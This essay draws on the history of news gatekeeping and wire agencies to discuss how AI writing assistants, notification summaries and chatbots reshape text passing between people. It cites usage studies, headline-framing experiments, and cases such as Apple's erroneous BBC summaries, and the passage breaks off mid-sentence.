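# Lessons from news gatekeeping history for governing AI systems that edit text

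## News gatekeeping and the AI systems that edit text

News gatekeeping is the work of deciding which accounts of events reach the public, and in what words. For most of the twentieth century, a fairly small group of reporters, wire agency editors, and editors and headline writers at newspapers and broadcasters did this work. Wire agencies, such as the Associated Press and Reuters, sold the same copy to many of these outlets. Around 1950, scholars began to measure what these people let through. By then, courts had long held publishers liable for what they printed, and the trade was building its own codes and complaints bodies.

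AI systems now do similar work to news gatekeepers, but on everyday writing. They reword an email before its author sends it, shorten a message for the recipient's phone, or answer a question so fully that the reader never opens the source page. An AI text intermediary is a system that composes, rewrites, shortens or summarises text passing between people.

### Channels and gates

The idea of a gatekeeper comes from a study of food. During the Second World War, the US government wanted families to eat more of the foods they usually refused, such as kidneys and hearts, and the psychologist Kurt Lewin studied whom it would have to persuade. He reasoned in 1943 that people mostly eat what is on the table, so he asked how food gets there. It arrives through channels, including the grocer's shop and the family garden, and each channel consists of steps such as buying, storing and cooking. There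 is a gate at the entrance to each channel and between steps, where somebody lets the food through or turns it away. In the households Lewin studied, this gatekeeper was usually the wife, so the campaign needed to persuade wives rather than husbands.

Lewin also noticed that the pressures on an item change once it is through a gate. A high price discourages a family from buying a cut of meat, but once they have bought it, the price makes them careful not to waste it. In 1947 Lewin remarked that news items travel through channels in much the same way. Voinea (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the metaphor from this remark to David Manning White's 1950 study of a newspaper editor nicknamed "Mr. Gates".

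In White's day, a story had to pass through several gates to reach a newspaper's readers. A reporter at a courthouse chose what to write down and sent a dispatch to the news agency's nearest bureau. An editor there checked it, often rewrote it, and decided whether it should go on the national wire or only a regional one. Other editors could shorten it again before it reached the agency's clients. At the newspaper, a wire editor received far more copy than the pages could hold, threw most of it away and trimmed the rest. The wire editor usually cut from the bottom, because agency writers put the main facts first so that any client could shorten a story to fit. Finally, a copy editor who had probably never spoken to the reporter wrote a headline to fit the column width, and many readers read only that headline.

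Each editor in this chain worked from the text the previous one had passed on, so an early mistake was hard to catch later. But each was an identifiable employee with a boss, and the agency's copy stayed on file, where anyone with access could compare it with the printed page.

Gatekeeping involves more than selection. *Rationalisation of the news* (Simon, 2025) uses Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos's 2009 definition, which also includes writing, editing, positioning, scheduling, repeating and "otherwise massaging information to become news". This breadth matters for AI text intermediaries because a writing assistant, which works for the author before the text goes out, hardly ever stops a message. If it is a gatekeeper at all, it is one because it changes the wording. News organisations use AI too. Simon interviewed 143 news workers at 34 publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany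 between 2021 and early 2024, and found AI in use at every stage from gathering to distribution. In those organisations a publisher is responsible for the result, but most AI editing happens in private and office correspondence, which has no publisher to take that responsibility.

### What framing means

An editor can steer readers without adding anything false. The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of this process, called framing, in 1993. In his account, to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text (easier to notice and remember), in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame, or what should be done. A frame may address all four of these questions or only one or two.

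Suppose a factory closes after its owner and the union fail to agree on wages. One newspaper's headline is "400 jobs lost as union rejects pay offer". Another's is "Owner shuts plant rather than raise pay". Both can be accurate, but the first presents the union's refusal as the cause, so the natural remedy is for the union to demand less. The second presents the owner's decision as the cause, which may lead readers to consider better protection for workers. The headlines have these different effects partly because of the facts each one omits.

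Framing in this sense doesn't change a text's factual claims, but an edit can also replace one claim with another. A system that rewrites for brevity or polish can change the framing or the claims without warning the user.

### Before sending, on arrival, in place of the source

Jeff Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy named the wider subject AI-mediated communication in 2020. They defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve a communicative goal. They proposed sorting such systems by several properties, including how much of the message the system changes, what it is optimised for, how freely it acts without supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver, which largely determines where it sits between them.

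**Before text is sent**, the intermediary edits it on the author's behalf. Examples are Gmail's "Help me write", Apple's Writing Tools, Microsoft's Copilot in Word and Outlook, WhatsApp's Writing Help, and Grammarly, which predates the others. The author sees the new wording and can reject it, at least in principle.

Some AI systems condense text for the recipient when it arrives. Apple's phones can reduce a stack of notifications to a line or two. Gmail and Outlook can summarise a long thread, and WhatsApp can do the same for unread messages. The recipient can normally still open the original, but its author doesn't know what the summary says.

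An intermediary **in place of the source** answers a question from material that other people wrote, which the reader may never see. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results, work this way, as do chatbots such as ChatGPT when they answer from web pages or a user's stored mail. This position fits the 2020 definition only loosely, since the writer of a web page and the person asking the question are not really in conversation. It is also the position most like a newspaper's, because a single system answers a great many strangers.

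One short message can pass through all of these. In a hypothetical case, money has gone missing from the residents' fund in a block of flats, and a tenant writes to a neighbour, "Police questioned Lee about the missing money." The tenant asks a writing assistant to tighten the sentence. It returns "Police suspect Lee took the missing money", which is four characters shorter but has the same number of words. The tenant glances at it and presses send. The neighbour's phone then shortens the message to "Lee stole money" in a notification.

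The tenant's draft said the police had questioned someone. Police question witnesses as well as suspects, so the draft left open who took the money. The assistant's version says the police suspect that person, which nothing in the draft supports. The notification omits the police and makes a flat accusation. If another resident later asks a chatbot with access to the building's messages what happened to the fund, the answer will draw on "suspect", because the tenant never sent the word "questioned".

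Nobody set out to accuse Lee. The tenant could have compared the draft with the edit but did not bother. The neighbour can read the milder wording in the message but cannot recover the original, and Lee sees neither version.

Actual edits go wrong in this way too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise student essays about self-driving cars, in some runs with an instruction to fix only the grammar. One student had written that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reversed the premise to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about efficient implementation. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, even though the reversed premise supports the opposite conclusion.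 All three models in the experiment were small and inexpensive, and stronger models may well edit more faithfully.

When an AI system edits text, the person who made a choice is harder to identify than in a newsroom, where a headline writer picks a word and can explain it the next day. Voinea, writing about news feeds and automated journalism, argues that gatekeeping power moves to the people who design and configure the systems, because an engineer who decides what a system should optimise acts somewhat like an editor who ranks one news value above another. That seems right for general policy, since somebody at the company did decide how short a notification should be. It fits the single sentence less well, because no engineer read the message about Lee, and the tenant, who did read it, had no say in how the assistant was built.

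### How much text passes through these systems

The most detailed evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming that used an automated classifier on a representative sample of conversations. About 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Writing was the leading use at work and made up 28.1% of messages overall, although its share had fallen to about 24% by mid-2025. Requests to edit or critique user-supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages, and translation another 4.5%.

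The United Nations University (UNU), summarizing the same study, reports that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day and that two-thirds of writing requests ask it to modify, edit or translate the user's own text. If writing makes up a quarter of all messages, users ask ChatGPT to rework their own text a little over 400 million times a day. Counting only editing and critique gives about 265 million requests, including some from users who wanted comments without a rewrite.

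ChatGPT has grown from 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site DoNews on 3 December 2026 in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Writing appears to have remained a major use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) gives worldwide shares from OpenAI's continuing usage data, in which writing accounts for 28.1% of all messages and 39.64% of those sent for work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the three leading uses. If people send as many messages per head as they did in 2025, and ask for the same things, they now make around 700 million requests a day to rework existing text. This extrapolation may be low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages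 a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

Ma and colleagues also provide data from outside OpenAI. They classified 37,845 Australian conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs whose users agreed to share them. Editing or critique made up 8.07% of the conversations and translation 9.06%, together about half of all the writing. These proportions match OpenAI's, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because people who accept free access in return for their logs are not typical users.

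The share is higher in offices. For *AI in the Enterprise*, a Microsoft study, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts to the chat version of Copilot from one week in February 2026. Almost a quarter asked for edits to text. Among the occupations they list, real estate and property management had the largest share of prompts in the broader category of refining existing content, at 38%. In banking, manufacturing and consulting, they found that editing was far more common in Copilot use than in the work people are officially employed to do. Their explanation is that few jobs in those industries count editing as an official duty, while people in all sorts of jobs ask Copilot for it. Copy-editing used to be a specialist's task, but many people now have something like a copy editor on call.

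All these figures understate how much text passes through AI systems. The ChatGPT numbers cover only one company's chatbot, and Microsoft's leave out the buttons inside Word and Outlook, such as the one that summarises an email thread. Neither set includes the notifications that phones condense or the answers that appear above search results. The message about Lee could have gone from draft to accusation without being counted in any of these figures.

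Which press rules suit the AI systems that now edit what people write to each other? The rules were made for organisations that publish under their own name to a large audience. They include liability for repeating another person's false statement, the duty to correct, bylines, complaints bodies, and limits on what a dominant supplier of news may do to its customers. Some could apply to a writing assistant or a notification summary with little change, but others depend on an editor having read the text and the public having seen the same version of it.

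## How editors and wire agencies selected the news

The law and the press's own codes hold editors responsible on the assumption that editors decide what readers see. Researchers who observed American wire editors in the 1940s and 1950s found that the editors had strong opinions and little time, and that they chose from copy someone else had already sorted.

### One wire editor's week

White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964) studies "Mr. Gates", the wire editor of a morning paper that sold about 30,000 copies in an industrial Midwestern city. He was in his mid-40s and had about 25 years' experience. The Associated Press (AP), the United Press and the International News Service supplied his copy. He chose and edited the national and international stories for the front page and the inside pages where they continued, and wrote their headlines.

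For a week in February 1949, Gates put every dispatch he turned down into a box beside his desk. He finished his pages at one in the morning, then spent up to two hours going through the box and writing on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember. White estimated that about 12,400 column inches of copy arrived that week, although his table of categories adds up to 11,910. Gates printed 1,297 inches, a little over a tenth.

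Gates noted that he rejected one story because "He's too Red" and another because he didn't care for suicides. He marked 16 pieces "Propaganda" and 18 "B.S.", and wrote "Never use this" on news of the Townsend Plan, a Depression-era scheme for old-age pensions. When White asked about his prejudices, he answered, "I dislike Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer". He added that he did little to help "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". White concluded that news selection is "highly subjective", the finding that later writers usually repeat.

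White's own count of the 1,333 reasons makes Gates look less wilful. Reese and Ballinger point out in *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (2001) that 640 of them, almost half, concerned lack of space. Most of the others were that a story was dull, vague or trivial, or that Gates was waiting for a later version. About 55, or 4%, suggest a fixed objection to a subject or to its taste.

An editor who rejects a story for lack of space has still decided that other stories deserve the space more. That week a Hungarian court was trying Cardinal Mindszenty, and all three agencies sent a statement in which an American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, criticised their coverage. Gates rejected it three times, writing "No space-pure propaganda" on the United Press version. Timing mattered too, because a story that could have made the front page at half past seven often had no chance at eleven, when the pages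 were nearly full.

Reese and Ballinger think White overstated the power of his editor, who mostly chose between agency stories that were much alike. They also object that a study of what gets in and what stays out misses changes to the wording. White had made such changes himself in 1947, while editing copy at another paper. He trimmed the columns of Westbrook Pegler, a conservative he disliked, until the managing editor noticed that they were getting shorter. White defended himself by pointing to a cut that had spared Catholic readers an insult. He later told Reese that he had tried to be objective, but that his liberal politics had undoubtedly affected the editing.

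### Editors who took what came

Gates could compare three agencies, but the wire editors studied in *Across the Desk* (Gieber, 1956) worked at 16 Wisconsin afternoon dailies that took only AP. Gieber interviewed the editors, watched them work, asked them to save a day's rejected copy, and compared what AP sent with what the papers printed. Together the papers used 51% of the items. The most selective used 36.7% and the least selective 69.4%.

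Most of these editors said they had no time to weigh a story's content. In ten of the newsrooms, the composing room, where printers set the type, controlled the flow of copy, and the editor's main concern was keeping it supplied. Most editors admitted that they paid more attention to letter count than to meaning when they wrote headlines. Eleven did little copyreading and relied on AP to follow its own style.

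The editors called some stories "junk" or "childish", but Gieber found that these opinions generally had no effect on what they selected. Party politics had more influence. One editor at a strongly Republican paper rejected stories about Democrats, and six others displayed Republican news more prominently. An editor who accepts nearly every story can still favor one party by choosing which stories to put at the top of the page.

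All but one of the editors told Gieber they knew politics only from what they read. They admitted they could not judge whether AP was covering it adequately, since they had little to compare AP's coverage with. Gieber called the editors "passive" and AP "the real selector of telegraph news". He later repeated the study on small dailies in Indiana and, according to White, found the same thing.

In October 1966 another researcher, Paul Snider, went back to Mr. Gates, who was now 63 and still at the same newspaper. The newspaper now took only AP. Over five days Gates received 1,971 column inches and printed 631, or 32%. Spetz (1967) summarised the results in *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates* for a Swedish government board concerned with psychological defence.

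Gates accepted a third of the copy he received in 1966, compared with a tenth in 1949. The increase does not show that he had become as passive as the editors in Wisconsin, because he was receiving far less copy, fewer than 400 inches a day compared with about 1,700. He could no longer pick the best-written of three accounts, so if he wanted a story and disliked AP's version, he had to rework it himself. Gates said that an editor should be absolutely neutral and that he thought he had succeeded. Snider thought Gates still picked the news that he liked and believed his readers wanted.

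### Whether the agency's mix sets the paper's mix

In 1949 Gates had told White, "I go for human interest stories in a big way", but White's table shows that he printed about 7% of the human-interest copy he received, compared with 11% of all copy and 31% of the science news. Human interest still filled more of his space than any other category (23%) because it made up 35% of what the agencies sent.

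Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw pointed out this pattern in 1976. They ranked the categories of news by how much the agencies sent and again by how much Gates used, then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was .64 for 1949 and .80 for 1966. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, describe these as correlations across seven categories. But the original tables have thirteen, and ranking all thirteen gives the same figures, so McCombs and Shaw probably used the full tables.

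Whitney and Becker also cite a 1965 study by David Gold and Jerry Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single AP wire for news from outside their own area. Across 13 categories, the rankings of what AP supplied and what the papers used had a coefficient of concordance of .915. This coefficient measures agreement among many rankings at once, and 1 again means perfect agreement.

The agreement was over the proportions of each kind of news, and papers could still choose quite different stories. In Guido Stempel's 1959 study of six small Michigan dailies, only 8 of 764 wire stories appeared in all six papers. Readers in two towns could therefore get the same balance of crime, politics and disasters from different stories.

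This evidence doesn't prove that the agencies caused the papers' mix of news, because agency and newspaper editors came from the same trade and perhaps agreed about how much crime or politics a day's news should contain. Whitney and Becker designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. In May 1979, 46 editors at newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, each received two stacks of cards, or files, printed with the opening paragraphs of news stories. Each file held 98 stories, and the editors had to pick 21 from each.

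The balanced file contained 14 stories in each of seven categories. The unbalanced file copied the proportions an agency normally sent, with plenty of international and political news and little about labour. Five journalism teachers and staff with editing experience had rated every item beforehand, so that the stories in each category were about equally newsworthy in both files. About half the editors started with each file.

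| Category | Balanced file: share of file | Balanced file: share of picks | Unbalanced file: share of file | Unbalanced file: share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
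| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

The correlation between what the editors received and what they chose was .71 with the unbalanced file. Both explanations predict a result like this, but the balanced file can distinguish between them. If the editors had shared the agencies' idea of a proper mix, they would have rebuilt it from the balanced file by taking a lot of politics and very little labour news. Instead, the correlation between the usual agency mix and their picks from the balanced file was −.41, and the correlation between the same editors' two sets of picks was −.046. With only seven categories, neither of these two figures differs reliably from zero. The editors had no stable mix of their own that happened to match the agencies'.

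The editors took far more accidents and national news from the balanced file than an even draw would give. They therefore had preferences and were not simply picking at random, although 21 cards drawn at random would also match a file's proportions on average. If they had applied the same preferences to the unbalanced file, accidents would have made up about 11% of their picks and politics about 16%. The actual shares were 7.3% and 21.7%, almost exactly those in the file. This supports Whitney and Becker's view that editors treated the proportions as a cue to how much of each kind to run, but does not prove it, because the two files contained different stories.

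International news is the clear exception. It made up almost a quarter of the unbalanced file but only 13.4% of the picks, and it was also the least popular category in the balanced file. Excluding it raises the correlation from .71 to .97. So a supplier can send a lot of one kind of news and still not get it printed if editors everywhere think their audience doesn't want it.

A correlation across only seven categories is also weak evidence. Whitney and Becker's significance level of .037 for the .71 correlation appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about .07. The editors were sorting cards for half an hour, with no pages to fill and no rival's front page to consider. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of agency influence than the studies of Gates or the Iowa papers, because the researchers changed the supply of stories and kept the editors the same.

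### How much agency copy outlets reuse

Newspapers also became alike because smaller papers followed larger ones. Breed (1955) described this as if the smaller papers' editors employed the larger paper's staff to help make up the page. Agency copy is easier to trace, because researchers can compare the wording.

The largest British count of reused copy is in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* by Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008). They checked 2,207 home news items from two weeks in spring 2006, in four quality newspapers and the *Daily Mail*, for text matching material from news agencies, other media and public relations firms. They judged that 30% of the items came wholly from agencies or other media, 19% came mainly from them, and 13% mixed such copy with other information. They found no such copy in 25%. Of 402 radio and television items, 27% were wholly or mainly derived from it.

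These figures measure something different from Gieber's. His 51% was the share of AP's output that the papers printed, while the British 49% is the share of the papers' home news that came from agencies or other media. A paper could print all of a short agency file and still write most of its own news.

Readers had little chance of noticing that newspapers were using agency copy. Only 1% of the items were credited to an agency, while 72% carried a journalist's name. The *Daily Telegraph* ran a front-page story about problems at the Wembley stadium site under a reporter's byline. Most of its main facts and quotations were in the previous day's copy from the Press Association, Britain's main domestic agency, and the rest had already appeared in two other newspapers. Lewis and colleagues accept that a reporter who used the same sources as an agency might arrive at the same words, but they think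 this unlikely because most journalists look at the agency's version before writing their own.

A longer report from the same project, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism* by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, attributes much of this to workload. The number of journalists on national newspapers had stayed fairly level over twenty years, but they were producing three times as much copy. The agencies were under similar pressure. Press Association reporters complained of writing up to ten stories a day, which left them dependent on press releases. A company's wording could therefore reach a newspaper through an agency and look like independent reporting. In *The Silent Partner*, Johnston and Forde (2011) traced press releases along this route through Australian Associated Press and described a media culture that took agency copy as "gospel" and reused it without checking.

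Publishing online seems to have increased newspapers' dependence on wire agencies. *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* (Welbers, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2018) used software to compare political news in Dutch national newspapers with copy from the country's main agency, ANP. It found that ANP's influence on the print editions had grown only slightly between 1996 and 2013, but that the online editions depended on it heavily and resembled one another as a result. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) also found that Dutch outlets relied on ANP more online than in print.

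*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2020) tracked the online output of French news media throughout 2013. A quarter of the stories appeared at another outlet in under four minutes, which left little time for checking, and much of the text was copied. But outlets that produced original material tended to attract more readers, so copying did not remove the reward for reporting.

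### More wire copy, less party bias

Uniform news can improve on what came before. Many American newspapers of the mid-nineteenth century openly supported a party. An agency that sold the same story to Republican and Democratic papers had a commercial reason to leave out partisan insults.

In *News Bias and the Telegraph*, Shaw (1967) tested whether news became less partisan as agency copy spread. He sampled English-language dailies in Wisconsin from the October before each presidential election between 1852 and 1916, and coded 1,097 campaign stories. He counted a story as biased if its value statements left a favourable or unfavourable impression of a candidate. Between the 1880 and 1884 elections, the share of stories that came by wire rose from 47.4% to 88.5%, and the share of all stories that were biased fell from 42.1% to 3.3%.

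The switch to wire copy accounts for only about half of the decline in biased stories. In elections up to 1880, 23.2% of wire stories and 53% of other stories were biased. From 1884 onwards, the figures were 1.4% and 34.7%. If the earlier rates had stayed the same while the wire's share grew, the overall share of biased stories would have fallen from about 48% to 28%. It fell to about 7% because bias also declined within each kind of story.

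The change in wire stories was mostly that newspapers stopped tampering with them. Shaw's coders looked for signs that a newspaper had altered agency copy, such as an added partisan opening paragraph, and rarely found any after 1880. To explain the change in other stories, Shaw suggested that local reporters had learned to imitate the agencies' style, but he presented this as a conjecture that needed a separate study.

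The sociologist Michael Schudson doubts that the telegraph made the news less biased. *Toward a Troubleshooting Manual for Journalism History* (1997) points out that the wire's share rose from nothing in 1852 to almost half in 1880 without any fall in bias. If wire copy makes news neutral, that rise should have had some effect. Schudson also thinks the 1884 election was unusual, because most Wisconsin papers were Republican and several prominent Republican papers around the country had abandoned the party's candidate, James G. Blaine, over questions about his integrity. He gives more weight to reforms that weakened the parties and to the slow growth of journalism as a profession. He notes that strident partisanship still sold very well in the 1890s, when William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer led in circulation.

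Bias did not decline before 1880, which is a serious problem for Shaw's explanation. The peculiar election of 1884 is a smaller problem, since it could explain that year's sudden drop but not the low scores in the next eight elections. Schudson also counts a rise in bias between 1888 and 1892 against Shaw, but Shaw's account would predict that rise, because the wire's share fell to 65.5% in 1892, its lowest point after 1880. The most likely explanation is that agency copy gave papers a cheap and less partisan way to fill their columns, and that they began to print it unaltered when party loyalty was already weakening.

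Shaw's definition of bias also covers only the wording. An agency could favour a candidate by sending more of his speeches, or by ignoring a scandal, and each story would still count as unbiased. Readers of a partisan local paper might find another with the opposite slant, but a slant in the agency's choice of stories reached all its clients at once. This is why the Associated Press's conduct in the disputed election of 1876 so alarmed critics. Sharing a supplier can make papers' wording more neutral and their selection of stories more uniform, and the neutral wording makes the uniformity harder to notice.

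### When different AI models give similar answers

Language models may be shared suppliers of this kind. They can make prose more neutral, and people who use different models may still get much the same text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The models varied in size and came from several developers, yet most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. The researchers also tested a wider set of open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and again found that each model tended to repeat itself and that different models tended to give similar answers.

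People also say that time is a river, so this example needs a human comparison. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may vary more. But if the pattern holds, a writer who distrusts one assistant and tries another gets a less independent second opinion than Mr. Gates got from his three agencies.

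These experiments let the models choose the content, whereas someone who asks for help with a draft has already chosen most of it. The tenant who wrote about Lee and the missing money had fixed the subject, the name and the event, so an assistant could affect only the wording. A model's influence should be greatest when the request leaves the most open, such as a letter of complaint from a one-line description, and smallest when the user wants only the spelling corrected. A summary falls in between, because the source limits what it can contain but the model selects what to leave out.

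A wire file was a fixed set of stories that every client received. A model writes something new for each user, so the nearest equivalent is its defaults, meaning what it tends to write when the user has not specified what they want. These defaults include how formal a refusal sounds, whether a complaint opens with thanks, and which point in a long thread comes first in the summary.

An AI system's defaults work like a wire file only if many people receive similar ones and send the results on largely unchanged. ChatGPT's usage figures leave little doubt that a single company's defaults reach enough people. A count like Gieber's could measure how much people change the results by comparing what an assistant suggested with what its users sent. A high acceptance rate would not by itself show that the assistant influenced what people sent, because they may accept a suggestion that says what they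 would have written anyway.

Whitney and Becker's design could deal with that problem. Researchers would give the same people two versions of an assistant that differed in one default, such as how often it softened a criticism. The default would have an effect of its own if the messages people sent became softer or harsher with the version, but not if people restored their usual tone both times. The result might well differ between defaults, just as the Ohio editors followed the file on politics and largely ignored it on international news.

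Such a study would also need a record of an assistant's suggestions, which ordinary use does not create. Each suggestion goes to one user, and rejected ones usually disappear. Researchers would have to collect suggestions with users' consent, or give a model the same requests many times and keep the answers.

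## How headlines and summaries change what readers take away

Readers see the copy editor's headline before the reporter's story, so it affects how they understand what follows. Many never read further. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and reported in 2024 that people made about three-quarters of the shares without clicking the link first.

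AI summaries now often appear where headlines used to, in phone notifications or above search results. Many people read no further, as many do with headlines. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's international survey now use AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points from 2025. Among people under 35, the figure is 16%.

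### The same story under different headlines

Percy Tannenbaum ran the best-known early experiment on headlines in 1953. He gave students the same newspaper report of a murder trial under one of three headlines. One headline was that the defendant admitted owning the murder weapon, another was that many people had had access to it, and the third was neutral. Students who saw the first headline were more likely to think the defendant guilty, and those who saw the second were more likely to think him innocent. The headline had less effect on students who had read the story thoroughly.

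Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, found that reading an article only partly corrects the impression left by a misleading headline. In their first experiment, people read factual articles and opinion pieces, some with headlines that stressed a secondary point instead of the main one. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen over the past year but fallen over the past decade. A headline about the rise was true but missed the article's main point.

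Readers of the factual articles remembered details that matched the headline better than other details. But their reasoning held up, and they expected burglaries to fall the next year whichever headline they had seen. The opinion pieces had a more worrying effect. One piece contrasted scientists' assurances that genetically modified food is safe with a dissenter's warning. People who read it under a headline about the risks later predicted more harm to public health than the article justified.

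The second experiment tested whether a headline about one person could affect readers' impression of another. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes how 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved, such as the culprit, the victim or the prosecutor. The headline and first paragraph were sometimes about someone other than the person pictured. The students generally preferred the victims and prosecutors to the culprits, but the headline still influenced how they felt about the face beside it.

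Ecker and colleagues offer two explanations. A headline pushes readers towards one interpretation before they have any details, and people find it hard to revise a first impression in memory even when the text corrects it. Both explanations should apply to any short text that comes before a longer one, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

Headlines do not always have these effects. Center for Media Engagement's *Clickbait headlines* cites earlier work in which headlines changed readers' feelings about political candidates and their perceptions of racial violence, but headlines like "gene causes high blood pressure" did little to make people think that genes determine what happens to them. Most of the experiments tested students soon after they had read a few articles. They show that a headline can skew a reader's understanding of one story, but not how much of that effect remains a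 month later, after the reader has seen other coverage of the same events.

### What editors gain from a stronger headline

It is harder to establish how often real headlines mislead, because the answer depends on what counts as misleading. In a 1980 study of newspaper headlines, F. T. Marquez called a headline accurate if its meaning matched the story's, ambiguous if its meaning was unclear, and misleading if its meaning differed from the story's. Ecker's burglary headline is a borderline case by that test, since every word of it was true. Press codes and defamation law each have their own definitions. In 2007 Blake Andrew compared headlines with their stories in Canadian coverage of the 2004 federal election, and found that someone who read only the headlines would have gotten a different picture of the campaign.

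Limited space explains some of the mismatch, as it did for the Wisconsin editors who counted letters. Online, where space is less limited, clicks matter more. The American website Upworthy, famous in the early 2010s for its emotional headlines, routinely showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors and kept the one that attracted the most clicks. It later gave its records to researchers. A 2023 analysis by Claire Robertson and colleagues covered 22,743 of these tests, with about 105,000 versions of stories, more than 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks.

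Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, while words associated with fear lowered it. Visitors clicked on about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so the 2.3% relative increase meant three or four extra clicks for every 10,000 views.

The effect on any single reader is tiny. But changing a word is easy, and a site that always keeps the winning headline will drift towards gloomier ones even if no editor wants that. The tests measured only clicks, so they cannot show whether the winning headlines were less accurate. A click test has no way to penalise inaccuracy, because readers click before finding out whether the headline was fair.

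### Apple's notification summaries

Apple began showing AI summaries of iPhone notifications in late 2024. One summary of a stack of BBC News app alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody for the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. According to 9to5Mac, the feature appears to have run together three BBC alerts, on Mangione, Syria and South Korea, with a semicolon after each.

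The BBC contacted Apple "to raise this concern and fix the problem", as Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reported in December 2024. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

Other errors also turned a weaker claim into a stronger one. The programmer Willison (2024) noted that the phone had summarized a *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant as "Netanyahu arrested". Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* recounts that another alert named Luke Littler as winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final, and that a third claimed the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

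Apple first promised to make it clearer when its software had changed the words, according to The Verge's *Apple says it will 'clarify' AI summaries after botching BBC headlines*. In January 2025 it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. They came back later that year with iOS 26, and users now choose whether to have them. Apple warns that summarising may change the meaning of the original headlines.

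Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model with about three billion parameters, running on the phone. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a small one is quick and lets private notifications stay on the device. This privacy also makes errors harder to find, because Apple's summary appeared on individual phones under the BBC's name and the BBC had no record of what its readers had seen.

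The original alerts were already headlines, each cut to a line by an editor who had the full story. The phone tried to shorten them further using only the words in the alerts. A headline like "Arrest warrant for Netanyahu" cannot lose many more words without becoming false.

### Google's replacement headlines

Google Discover is a feed of articles on Android phones and in the Google app. In December 2025 The Verge reported that Discover was showing some users AI-written headlines a few words long in place of the publishers' own. The technology site Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's new Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. Discover presented the article as "Steam Machine price revealed", though Valve had announced no price.

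Google called this a small experiment, but in January 2026 it told The Verge that the AI headlines had become a regular feature because they did well on user satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction has the same weakness as Upworthy's test. A reader who sees "price revealed" and scrolls on may be satisfied, and one who opens the article and finds no price is likely to blame Ars Technica, whose name is on it.

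In BBC research that accompanied a 2025 study of AI assistants, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. People also held the AI company responsible.

### How assistants answer questions about the news

That study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. It is among the largest tests of its kind. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a judgement that the source did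 not contain).

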